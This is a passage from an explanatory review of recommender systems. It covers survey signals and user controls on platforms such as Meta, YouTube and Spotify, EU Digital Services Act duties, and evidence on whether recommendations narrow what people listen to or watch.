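Besides surveys, the signals that companies use alongside engagement include quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is viewing it, for example on whether it is clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues found that most platforms give these scores substantial weight and accept some loss of engagement, at least at first. Many participants had seen quality fall as predicted engagement rose, particularly for political and health content. An internal Facebook analysis found that users were less likely to call a post "good for the world" if it was among those with the widest reach.

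The loss can be temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Goodrow reports that watch time eventually rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

The review had less evidence on surveys in particular. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them "worth your time", which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, but others were not. The reviewers knew of no clear public evidence on this link.

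Meta has since reported better results. In a test with more than 10 million users, its model for short videos increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ones by 6.84% and raised total engagement by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. The change in ratings is the most informative result because it comes from users' new survey answers rather than from the model's predictions.

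Meta's test shows that a survey term need not reduce engagement, but it is weak evidence about how often survey terms do. The company gave well-matched videos only a "modest boost", and it would have little reason to publish a survey model that drove users away. A service would learn more about the trade-off by raising the survey term's weight until watch time started to fall.

Larger questions are much harder to answer by survey. Each of 60 videos may be worth 30 seconds of someone's time, even if they regret the half-hour. A question about a single video misses this, so some platforms also ask about the last session or about users' satisfaction in general. Changes to ranking seldom change those answers noticeably. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking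 and a group that had gone without it for six months.

That null result is less reassuring than it may seem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, an experiment needs about

n = 16 / d²

answers in each group. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations requires 6,400 answers per group, and one of 0.01 requires 160,000. Even if Facebook had split its sample into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only effects above about 0.018. Cunningham and colleagues also caution that experiments on individuals miss any effect that works through publishers changing what they produce.

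### Which question to ask

The wording of a survey determines what the ranking will favour. Platforms have found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and between answers about whether a post makes the respondent angry and whether it would make people angry. Rating scales also cause problems because few people give anything below 4 out of 5, so YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

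*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions on a large social media platform run by Meta, where the researchers worked. The questions asked whether a video was worth the user's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers, across 18 countries. The surveys also appeared after videos that users had skipped, so the answers weren't limited to videos people had chosen to watch.

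When the researchers compared users' average answers within each type of content, answers about returning correlated with answers about whether a video was "worth your time" (0.63) and about interests (0.58). Intending to return was more closely related to finding the video worthwhile for learning and do-it-yourself content, and to interest for celebrity and fashion content. A service that picks one of these questions is therefore also choosing between kinds of content, probably without noticing.

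The team preferred the question about returning because it best predicted whether people came back the next day. They used it to adjust the ranking in a 14-day experiment and reported gains in engagement, retention and content quality. This is a sensible way to improve a retention forecast, but someone may expect to return to a kind of video they wish they watched less. Using the question to check whether retention reflects what people value is circular, because the company chose it for its agreement with retention.

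Companies can also choose survey questions to justify decisions they have already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Advocates of surveys want users to define value, but this works only if the company chooses the question before it knows which answers will suit it.

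### Telling Spotify what to play

A control avoids some of these problems because users decide for themselves what to say. Spotify's first controls mainly corrected mistakes in the log. Spotify acknowledged in *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) that its systems had until then treated everything a person streamed as representative of their taste. Users can now exclude individual songs and playlists. In September 2026, Spotify added a setting that keeps all children's and family music out of recommendations (Christoffel, 2026, *Spotify’s newest feature has been on my Apple Music wishlist for years*).

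In March 2026, Spotify announced Taste Profile for Premium subscribers in New Zealand. Users can inspect and correct the company's summary of their tastes, and can write requests that affect their home page, such as for more upbeat tracks for marathon training, according to Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization*. On 23 September the feature reached adult Premium subscribers in the United States, where changes appear within a few hours. Users can edit or delete their requests, but the requests only guide the recommender. TecnoAndroid's *Spotify Taste Profile* questions whether a sentence in a text box can redirect a system with years of listening history, and says the result will probably depend on how much weight Spotify gives the request.

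The best evidence on that comes from an offline test by Fazelnia and colleagues at Spotify, whose work on written taste profiles underlies the feature. They added requests to users' profiles and recalculated which tracks matched best. Across eight genres and moods, requests such as "more jazz" raised the share of the top 20 tracks that fitted the request from 56% to 74%. Requests for situations such as falling asleep produced larger shifts.

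Requests to avoid something failed. "No electronic music" moved the recommendations towards electronic music, because the system converts the text into an embedding, and a sentence rejecting a genre is still mostly about that genre. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that a service has to handle such requests separately, for example by filtering out the tracks. They used an experimental recommender, so their test doesn't show that the live feature makes the same mistake. They also didn't measure satisfaction, and they say that long-term measures of the profiles' value to users aren't available yet.

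Correcting a profile also depends on starting with a sensible one. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) gave two language models the same 90 days of one person's listening history. One model described a fan of British nu-disco and synthpop, and the listener rated that profile 7. The other described a taste for Latin American and Caribbean music, and the listener rated it 4.

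Spotify's controls for Release Radar, a weekly playlist of new songs, require less of both the user and the software. Since July 2026, listeners have been able to tap one of up to five options to limit the playlist, for example to a genre or to artists they have never heard. Spotify says the playlist reaches nearly 9 million people a week. That is about 1.2% of its monthly users, so even perfect controls for this playlist would leave most of Spotify's recommendations unchanged.

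### Who uses controls, and whether they work

Most platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said that, apart from following accounts, at most a few per cent of users touch the controls over ranking. People may leave these controls alone even if they are not content with what they get. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, when a setting that hides the number of likes on posts was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. Both figures depend heavily on the default, so neither measures how many people want the setting.

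Better placement also helps, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold through changes like this. The people who respond can also improve recommendations for everyone else. Facebook users gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive feedback, but the company used signals such as closing a post to train a model that predicted what other people would dislike. Using the model to rank posts raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8–10%. But some users report or hide posts to harm a rival, so platforms limit how much any one person's feedback counts.

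Negative feedback also captures preferences that engagement can't. Meta found that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see fewer posts of that kind. They may have liked it as a courtesy to a friend, and a service that recorded only the like would overestimate their interest in similar posts.

Independent tests have produced conflicting results on how well the buttons work for the people who press them. In 2022 Mozilla published an experiment with about 22,700 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos on YouTube. The button sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none in the control group. Mozilla then counted recommendations that resembled the rejected videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

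Liu, Wu and Resnick, in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), found "Not interested" far more effective. Their simulated users watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Clicking the button on the home page removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations there, but made little difference to the suggestions beside a playing video. The simulated users had no other history and pressed the button repeatedly, whereas Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to. A determined user can probably clear a topic from the home page, but one or two clicks will do much less. In the paper's survey of 300 American adults, 44% didn't know the button existed.

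### What European law requires

Companies do not have to offer any of these tools unless a law requires it. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which are services that store information for users and make it public, but it exempts most small firms. Covered platforms must explain in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria behind recommendations, why those criteria matter more than others, and how users can change them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them at any time from the place where they see the list.

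Article 38 also requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one option for each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests. This applies to services that the European Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X are on the list. Spotify was not on it in early 2026, and the definition of an online platform fits videos uploaded by users better than music that a service licenses from record companies.

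The Commission has mostly enforced these duties through investigations and negotiated changes. In June 2025 it made commitments by the shopping site AliExpress legally binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender. In February 2026 it opened a case against the shopping site Shein, partly over whether Shein explained its recommendations and offered an option without profiling. That month it also reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, breached separate legal duties to assess and reduce risks. By the end of February 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone under Article 27 or 38.

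Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but switched users back to the personalised feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice in the Netherlands. Meta said it would appeal. Given the evidence on defaults, the order matters because few people will choose the same setting every day.

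A feed without profiling lets people opt out of personalisation, but it doesn't help them improve it. Such a feed usually shows posts in chronological order. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. It also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% and 20% respectively, partly because the normal ranking included quality scores. Someone who wants fewer angry posts or more unfamiliar music may do better with a recommender that follows instructions.

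### Asking for more of the same

Following users' instructions could also narrow what they see. In the offline test at Spotify, repeated requests moved recommendations towards increasingly specific preferences. The effect of a request on diversity depends on what the listener was getting before. Suppose a jazz fan's top 20 contains 11 jazz tracks, with the other nine split equally between three genres. After a request for more jazz, it contains 15, with the other five still split equally. The list's diversity falls from 1.18 to 0.84 on the measure that Wang and colleagues used for topics. But if someone whose top 20 is entirely rock makes the same request and gets six jazz tracks, diversity rises from 0 to 0.61.

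Surveys can also narrow what people are shown, even when users haven't asked for that. Ranking by Meta's survey question about interests favors videos close to what people already know they like, although Meta reports that its system increased the supply of niche videos and reduced that of generic popular ones. Asking whether a song was a welcome surprise would instead favor songs that people like but didn't expect. An audit of Twitter that ranked posts by users' stated preferences also examined how this affected political variety.

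Some narrowing is a correction. A parent who excludes nursery rhymes will get a less varied but better home page. A harder case is a request that outlasts its purpose, such as a note asking for calm piano music during exam season. A control that lasts for one session avoids this problem, but a Taste Profile note remains until the user edits or deletes it. A service could let such notes expire, or ask the listener after a month whether they still apply.

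## Does recommendation narrow what people consume?

People can narrow their own recommendations by asking for more of what they like, but the more common worry is that recommenders narrow them without being asked. In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser called this a "filter bubble", in which software shows each person an ever smaller range of things that already suit them. The music Spotify's software plays for people is less varied than the music they choose themselves, but nobody has established how much of that gap the software causes. Studies of other services have found that recommendations narrow what each person consumes, widen it or leave it about the same. They disagree largely because they measured different things and compared recommendation with different alternatives.

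### Two measures of variety

Many studies use Shannon entropy, −Σ p ln(p), to measure variety, and Google's researchers applied it to topics in their work on frequent visitors. For podcasts, p is the share of a person's plays in each category. Someone who plays five comedy podcasts, three true-crime podcasts and two news podcasts has an entropy of 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32, or 1.03. Someone who plays ten comedy podcasts has an entropy of 0. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy, about 2.8 for the first listener.

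The result depends on how artists are categorized. Manuel Moussallam, a researcher at the French streaming service Deezer, says that classifying the singer Maître Gims as pop or as rap can have a huge impact on his team's results (Koppe, 2021, *Do algorithms keep playing the same old song?*). If half of a listener's plays are by Gims and half are by rappers, the entropy of their genres is 0.69 when Gims is classified as pop and 0 when he is classified as rap.

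Entropy also ignores how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that it gives the same value to someone who alternates between two Beatles songs and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They used a generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, instead. It relies on an embedding that represents each song as 40 numbers. Spotify produces the embedding from more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, by training a model to guess a song from its neighbours in the playlist. Songs that often appear together end up with similar numbers. The score is then

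μ = Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j

GS = Σ w_j cos(s_j, μ) / Σ w_j

where s_j is the vector for song j, w_j is the number of times the listener played it, and μ is the average of everything they played. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A specialist's songs all lie close to their average, so a high score means little variety.

Suppose each song is represented by two numbers instead of 40, with the funk song at (1, 0) and the chant at (0, 1). A listener who plays them equally has an average of (0.5, 0.5). Each song has a cosine of 0.71 with that average, so the GS-score is 0.71. If the two Beatles songs have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, their fan scores 0.95.

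| Ten plays | Entropy across songs | GS-score |
|---|---|---|
| Two Beatles songs, five plays each | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Funk song and chant, five plays each | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Funk song nine times, chant once | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The Beatles fan is more diverse than the last listener when measured by entropy, but less diverse when measured by GS-score. Among Spotify's users the two measures usually agree, with a correlation of −0.77 between GS-score and entropy across genres. The correlation is negative because a high GS-score means low variety.

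### What Spotify plays and what people choose

Anderson and colleagues, all of whom worked at Spotify, started with about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. They limited most of the analysis to paying subscribers, because the free version restricts what people can play. For each user they calculated one GS-score for organic listening and another for programmed listening. They counted listening to other users' playlists as organic.

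For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less diverse than organic listening. Compared with people aged 18 to 24, those aged 45 or over tended to have less diverse organic listening and more diverse programmed listening.

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) incorrectly reports that personalised recommendations led to greater individual diversity in the Spotify study. The Spotify study found that recommendations were associated with less diverse listening, and it notes that recommendation may not be the cause. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and explore on their own at other times, or the recommender may push them towards narrower listening.

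The score may contribute to the gap because it tends to be higher when it averages fewer songs. A single song always scores 1. Four equally played songs whose vectors are at right angles to one another score 0.5, and sixteen score 0.25. Someone who plays only a little programmed music will therefore tend to look like a specialist in it.

Anderson and colleagues also followed people over time. The diversity of a person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between one month's scores and the next and 0.56 between scores a year apart. Compared with users whose listening became less diverse over the year, those whose listening became more diverse had moved towards their own playlists and away from radio, charts and editorial playlists. Leaving programmed listening may have broadened their range, but both changes could equally have come from something else, such as starting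 a new job, picking up colleagues' tastes and building new playlists as a result.

A randomised test in the same paper gives a reason to expect some narrowing, though it did not measure diversity. For a week, 540,000 users of Spotify's free version heard its "All Out" playlists, each devoted to one decade, with the songs ranked by popularity, by relevance (the cosine between the song's vector and the user's average vector), or by a neural network trained to predict whether the user would finish the song.

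| Change in ranking | Listeners | Streams | Skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| From popularity to relevance | Generalists | +10.0% | +4.7% |
| | Specialists | +25.7% | +2.9% |
| From relevance to neural network | Generalists | +1.8% | +0.9% |
| | Specialists | +1.3% | −9.8% |

A service that wants more streams therefore has a reason to play songs close to a listener's existing taste, especially if the listener is a specialist. The GS-score also averages nearly the same quantity as relevance, so ranking by relevance favours songs that make a person's programmed listening look specialised. Some of the gap between programmed and organic listening thus comes from the ranking method.

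The formula may also explain why generalists gained less. The average of a funk song and a chant lies halfway between them, and the songs closest to that point may resemble neither. A recommender that kept several averages for a generalist, one for each kind of music they like, could be relevant without being so narrow.

### Diverse listeners and retention

Anderson and colleagues also checked which users were still active a year later and which users of the free version had started to pay. They compared people with similar numbers of plays and reported each group's rate in percentage points above or below the average for all users.

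| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped using Spotify, least active subscribers | +30 | +5 |
| Stopped using Spotify, highly active subscribers | +3 | −7 |
| Started paying, most active free users | +3 | +38 |

These differences are very large, and among active users variety predicted retention better than the amount of listening did. Anderson and colleagues caution that variety may not be what keeps people subscribed. Someone who loves music is likely both to listen widely and to keep a subscription. Among the least active subscribers, the comparison may also reflect remaining differences in activity, since a person who tried one song and left gets the most specialised score possible.

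Google's live experiments are better evidence that variety itself can bring people back. They gave a recommender more reward for items that broadened a person's topics, and this increased visits. But the experiments ran on a different kind of service, and they rewarded variety only in combination with the usual measure of engagement. A music service that pursued only a low GS-score could get one by playing songs at random. Anderson and colleagues give this as a reason the causal question is hard to test, since "diverse" listening can mean anything from a carefully chosen mix to noise.

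### An experiment with podcasts

Random assignment can separate a recommender's effect on people from differences in who uses it. In a review for the British government, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*, Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) found that large public experiments of this kind are rare. Computer scientists who study bias and diversity in music recommendation mostly use simulations or data that only company employees can see.

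Spotify ran one such experiment on podcasts, which Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. It ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Each user saw a row of ten shows called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. The control group saw the most popular shows among users of the same gender, age group and country. The treatment group saw shows that a neural network picked using each person's demographic details and the music they had played.

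Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90%, from a low base of about 0.08 streams per person. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity, measured as entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories, was 11.51% lower in the group given personalised recommendations. Aggregate diversity was 5.96% higher in that group. Holtz and colleagues measured it by how far each streamer's mix of categories was from the group's average mix. Listeners given personalised recommendations therefore looked more specialised and less like one another.

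The first of these differences is not a causal effect. Random assignment makes the two full groups alike, but the recommendations influenced who streamed a podcast, so the people who streamed are not a random part of either group. Personalisation increased the number of people who tried a podcast by 36%. Apart from that increase, the following figures are invented.

| 1,000 people in each group | Popular shows | Personalised shows |
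|---|---|---|
| People who stream in either case | 100, average entropy 0.60 | 100, average entropy 0.60 |
| People who stream only if shows are personalised | None | 36, average entropy 0.34 |
| Average entropy among streamers | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Average entropy among all 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.072 |

In this example, average entropy falls by 11.5% among streamers, although nobody's listening has narrowed, because the personalised row attracts newcomers who try only a show or two. Across all users, average entropy rises by 20%, because those newcomers would otherwise have played nothing and counted as zero. The real experiment produced almost the same results, a fall of 11.51% among streamers and a rise of 21.16% across all users. These two averages therefore can't show whether personalisation narrowed anyone's choice of podcasts.

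Holtz and colleagues tried to solve this by estimating the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast under either system. They found that personalisation lowered these people's entropy by 0.070. But they had only each user's age, gender and length of time on Spotify to work out who these people were. They had to assume that, among users alike in those respects, those who would stream only with a personalised suggestion would listen in the same way as those who would stream without one. If those traits are poor predictors of who would have streamed anyway, this method mostly reproduces the raw difference between streamers in the two groups, which was 0.071.

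Holtz and colleagues split each stream equally among all of a podcast's categories, so entropy also depends on how many categories its creators chose to list. One play of *World's Best Parents*, which had four categories, gives an entropy of 1.39, while playing one comedy podcast and one true-crime podcast, each with a single category, gives 0.69. Newcomers who needed the personalised row averaged about 1.5 streams, so the number of categories per show could matter a good deal. Holtz and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall came from people choosing shows with fewer categories.

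The experiment also covers only podcasts, although all the participants already used Spotify for music. Someone who starts listening to a single true-crime podcast and doesn't change their music habits has broadened their overall listening, even if their podcast entropy is low.

The recommendations may have affected choices elsewhere in the app. People in the treatment group streamed 10% more podcasts from outside the home page, and the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower among people who streamed any there. The entropy figure has the same selection problem. The differences shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. That is mild evidence against a lasting change in taste, although the test was short and Spotify gave everyone the personalised row later in May.

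### Repetition and range on Deezer

On Deezer, people who chose nearly all their own music appeared to have the least varied listening. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) studied a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers in France, about 51 million plays. They grouped users by how they found the music they played. The largest group, at 62%, was "very organic", and a typical member chose 94% of their plays through search, favourites or their own playlists. Another 11% relied mainly on algorithms, 8% made heavy use of playlists by Deezer's editors, and the remaining 19% were organic to a lesser degree.

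The researchers measured dispersion, the number of different songs a user played divided by their total plays. Very organic users, who made little use of recommendations, had the lowest dispersion, even compared with people who listened equally often. Those who made some use of recommendations repeated songs less.

This and the Spotify result can both be true because dispersion measures how often people repeat songs, while the GS-score measures how far apart the songs are. The next example assumes that songs from different genres have vectors at right angles and that any two techno tracks have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

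| 100 plays | Dispersion | GS-score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten songs from ten genres, ten plays each | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 techno tracks, one play each | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The first listener repeats everything but ranges widely, while the second hears only techno but never the same track twice. If people's own collections resemble the first case and programmed listening resembles the second, the findings from Spotify and Deezer can both be right. Spotify's researchers compared two kinds of listening by the same person, while Deezer's compared different people. The heavy users of recommendations in Deezer's study may have been restless listeners to begin with.

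Villermet and colleagues also measured algorithmic and editorial recommendations separately. They divided artists into four groups with equal total plays, ranging from the 73 most popular artists to more than 166,000 of the least popular. Algorithms supplied 9% of plays for the top 73 and between 15% and 18% for each of the other groups. Editors' playlists supplied 8% of plays in the two more popular groups and 5% in the other two. So at Deezer, algorithms led people away from the biggest stars, while editors led people towards them. Spotify's category of programmed listening combines the two, so a change in the balance between them could alter the diversity of programmed listening without any change to the recommender.

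Villermet and colleagues then compared Deezer's users with 39 French radio stations. Most stations repeated songs far more than the users did, but FIP and France Musique, two public stations with eclectic programming, repeated them less than any group of users. Users were close to the middle of the stations in the popularity of the artists they played. The researchers suggest the term "filter niches" instead of "filter bubbles" because the pattern depends on the user and the kind of recommendation.

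One of them, Thomas Louail, told Koppe that the results rule out both the theory that recommendations always limit people's choices and the theory that they guarantee more variety. That is a reasonable reading of the patterns, but it goes slightly too far as a claim about effects, because the data do not show what the listeners would have played without recommendations. Louail added that the team still knew nothing about listeners' expectations or the situations in which they used each feature.

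### Compared with what?

Whether recommendation narrows what people consume depends on what it is compared with. Several comparisons are legitimate, each for a different question. Suppose someone's programmed listening has an entropy of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for the CD collection they had before streaming, 1.5 for their organic listening now and 1.4 for a playlist of current hits. Their programmed listening is then 20% more diverse than their CD collection, 20% less diverse than what they now choose for themselves and 14% less diverse than the hits.

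The control group in the podcast experiment saw popular shows, and a list of popular shows is likely to mix categories because it has to suit many people. A personalised list that fits one person's interests will usually be narrower. The comparison also makes a rise in aggregate diversity likely. Every German man aged 25 to 29 in the control group saw the same ten shows, so almost any personalisation would make these men's listening less alike. Zielnicki and colleagues found the same in a simulation at Netflix, where showing everyone the most popular titles concentrated viewing on fewer of them. These results are useful to a company choosing between a personalised page and a popular one, but they don't show what people would consume without recommendations.

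Lee and Hosanagar (2019) ran a randomised experiment in online retail. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, a control group received no recommendations, while others saw products that people had viewed or bought alongside the one on the page. Holtz and colleagues report that recommendations had a neutral or positive effect on individual diversity and lowered aggregate diversity. They found the reverse in their own study of podcasts.

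The type of recommendation probably matters here as well as the baseline. A list of products that other people also bought can add variety to a shopper's basket by showing them something they weren't looking for, but it can show the same additions to everyone who looks at the same product. The Spotify row, by contrast, offered different people different shows and matched each show to existing tastes. Holtz and colleagues also point out that retail studies usually count individual products, whereas their study counted categories. A shopper who buys three brands of shampoo instead of one has become more diverse in products but not in categories.

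*The editor vs. the algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019) reports a field experiment on a news site. According to Holtz and colleagues' summary, personalisation lowered the diversity of what individuals read, including in sections of the site that were not personalised. Editors deliberately mix politics, sport and culture on a front page, so its diversity is hard for an algorithm to match. On Deezer, by contrast, editors mainly steered people towards well-known artists. Whether an algorithm narrows consumption more than an editor does therefore depends partly on what the editor is trying to do.

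*Changing Their Tune*, by Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, followed a panel of listeners and found, according to Anderson and colleagues, that people who took up streaming listened to more music and to more diverse music. This is good evidence that streaming as a whole broadened listening, but it can't show what the recommender contributed. Subscribers also gain access to millions of songs and can try another one at no extra cost, whereas people who buy albums pay for each one they end up disliking. Recommendations could have narrowed listening while the larger catalogue broadened it by more.

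Comparing programmed with organic listening most directly addresses the common worry about filter bubbles, but organic listening is not what people would play without recommenders. As Villermet and colleagues note, a user may discover a song through an algorithm and then add it to their own playlist. Later plays of that song count as organic. If recommendation introduces someone to Ethiopian jazz, their later plays of it may make their organic listening more diverse, and programmed listening look narrow by comparison.

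People's tastes may narrow even without recommendation software. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens in which the variety of films that users watched fell over time, but fell less among users who followed recommendations. With only a before-and-after comparison, researchers would have blamed the recommender for a decline that it may have slowed. Pappalardo and colleagues also describe a study of the Chinese shopping site Taobao that divided users the same way but found a narrower range among those who followed recommendations. Neither study assigned people at random to follow recommendations, so the opposite results could come from differences between the two systems or between the kinds of people who trusted them.

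### Better recommenders and the middle of the catalogue

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, run between February and April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

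The improvements raised total viewing and the share of it that came from recommendations. They also shifted viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it has too little information to identify a person's best title. Better software can identify a good match from less data, so it suggests hits less often.

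A hypothetical example shows why moderately popular titles gain most when a recommender improves. Suppose the best title is moderately popular for 30 of every 100 viewers and obscure for 2. If a better recommender finds the best title for another 10% of the first group and another 20% of the second, 3 more viewers get a moderately popular title and only 0.4 more get an obscure one. Obscure titles gain very few viewers even though the improvement works twice as well for them.

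This is strong evidence that improving a mature recommender doesn't have to concentrate viewing on hits. It agrees with the earlier simulation, and random assignment makes it more convincing. But the experiment, like the simulation, measured concentration across all viewers, so it can't show whether the range of what each person watched grew or shrank.

Aridor and colleagues expect similar results for music where a service already matches popular tracks well and has enough data on moderately popular ones. In a catalogue of 100 million tracks, much of the music probably has too little data, so the least-known musicians may gain little even as listening moves away from the most popular artists.

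The setting can also change the result for a single algorithm. An earlier study using data from Last.fm, a site popular with keen music fans, found that a neural recommender suggested less local music than people in each country already played, while an older method suggested more. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 30,000 Deezer users in France, Germany and Brazil. The size of these biases, and sometimes their direction, changed with the number of tracks recommended and with whether the model learned from one country or all of them. The definition of local music mattered too. Among French streams with a country label, 50% were local based on where the artist was mainly active, but 34% were local based on the artist's country of origin.

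None of these studies shows what music listeners would have played over a year without programmed listening. A streaming service could find out by withholding it from a small random group, much as Netflix withheld its updates, and comparing everything that group played with what other listeners played. Two months would probably be too short, because songs people discover through recommendations take time to enter their own playlists, and listeners without Autoplay would need time to find other sources of new music, such as friends or the radio.

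## Why do familiar items win?

Part of the gap between what Spotify plays for people and what they choose themselves may come from a tendency to recommend familiar music. This tendency could have at least three causes. Listeners may enjoy songs more once they know them. It may also be easier to predict whether listeners will like songs they know, so the recommender ranks those first even when an unfamiliar song would please them just as much. And each round of recommendations may shape the listening data used for the next, so that songs the service played early on continue to be recommended more than others. If the service plays familiar songs because listeners enjoy them more, it is working as it should. But if the cause is poor prediction or a feedback loop, listeners are missing songs they would have liked.

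### The pleasure of repetition

People return to songs far more often than to films or books. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2022 listening of 4,070 Deezer users. The average user had about 840 tracks in the data and played each about eight times. The data excluded tracks that a user played only once, so the average number of plays per track would be lower across everything people tried.

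Familiar items win partly because people like familiarity itself. Ward, Goodman and Irwin reported in *The Same Old Song* (2014) that people who said they wanted more unfamiliar music still tended to choose songs they knew. Psychologists call the underlying tendency the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more just because they have encountered it before. Liking usually rises over the first few encounters, peaks, and then falls as the song grows stale.

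Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) found the same pattern in streaming logs from Deezer, where users' interest in a new song rose over the first repetitions and declined after a peak. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) studied how people stop returning to items in several kinds of repeated consumption. They found that few items stayed in a person's life for long, and that the gaps between uses lengthened before the person gave an item up, which is consistent with growing boredom.

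Logs can exaggerate the rising part of the curve, because people who dislike a song stop playing it. Suppose 100 people try a song, 60 dislike it and leave, and the other 40 love it from the start. Average liking is much higher at the third play than at the first, although nobody's opinion has changed. To rule this out, researchers have to decide how often people hear the song. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* (2020) describes an experiment that did this, in which 19 people received unfamiliar songs one, two or three times over six weeks through Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist. A month later, the researchers asked the participants whether they had gone back to the songs. The design is right, but 19 people are too few to measure the effect precisely.

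People also differ in how much repetition they want. ACSH's *The Soundtrack of Aging in a Zero-Click Culture* describes a study that followed 43,000 Last.fm users for 15 years. Some replayed a small collection, some mixed repeats with discoveries, and others tried a track once and moved on. By their mid-thirties, people were listening less. Stat Significant's *Which Songs Do We Replay the Most* reports that younger listeners on the internet radio service AccuRadio replay songs more than older ones, but also skip more and sample more channels. People who replay songs often can therefore also be looking for new music, and a recommender that treats frequent replays as a sign of low curiosity will make wrong predictions about them.

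Unfamiliar music can also appeal to people. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge lists in which less popular songs had replaced some of the hits. Participants knew fewer of the songs, which made them feel they were discovering music that enriched their taste, and this feeling could increase their overall satisfaction. So even if people like known songs more on average, they may prefer a list that includes some unfamiliar ones.

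### How listeners approach unfamiliar music

The Deezer study shows how people take up a new kind of music. Moscati and colleagues asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that unfamiliar styles intrigued them and that they wanted to find out more. They then sorted tracks into 128 groups, putting tracks together if they often appeared in the same users' playlists. A group counted as new to a user if they had not played it in their first six months of listening.

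Users' stated interest only weakly predicted how much they explored. In the following week, users who answered 4 tried about 8.5 new groups on average, compared with about 7 for those who answered 1. The correlation across all users was only 0.06. Interest was more closely related to how evenly people spread their listening, but that correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation between users. People who say they have no interest in unfamiliar styles evidently play some anyway, although a recommender, a friend or someone else in the household may have chosen part of it.

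People usually start exploring a new group of tracks with its popular ones. Moscati and colleagues measured popularity as the logarithm of a track's total plays, and found that the first track was on average 26% above its group's average. If a typical track in the group had 1,000 plays, the first would have about 6,000. First tracks were also less typical of the group than most. Over the next nine tracks, users moved towards songs that were less popular and more typical. The most interested users started with less popular tracks than the least interested users did. The difference was modest, about as large as the drop in popularity over three further tracks.

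This suggests introducing someone to jazz with a well-known crossover record and leaving the hard bop for later. It also shows how a recommender can misinterpret a skip. If it starts with an obscure but very typical track and the listener skips it, the skip will count against jazz in general, when the listener may only have needed an easier start.

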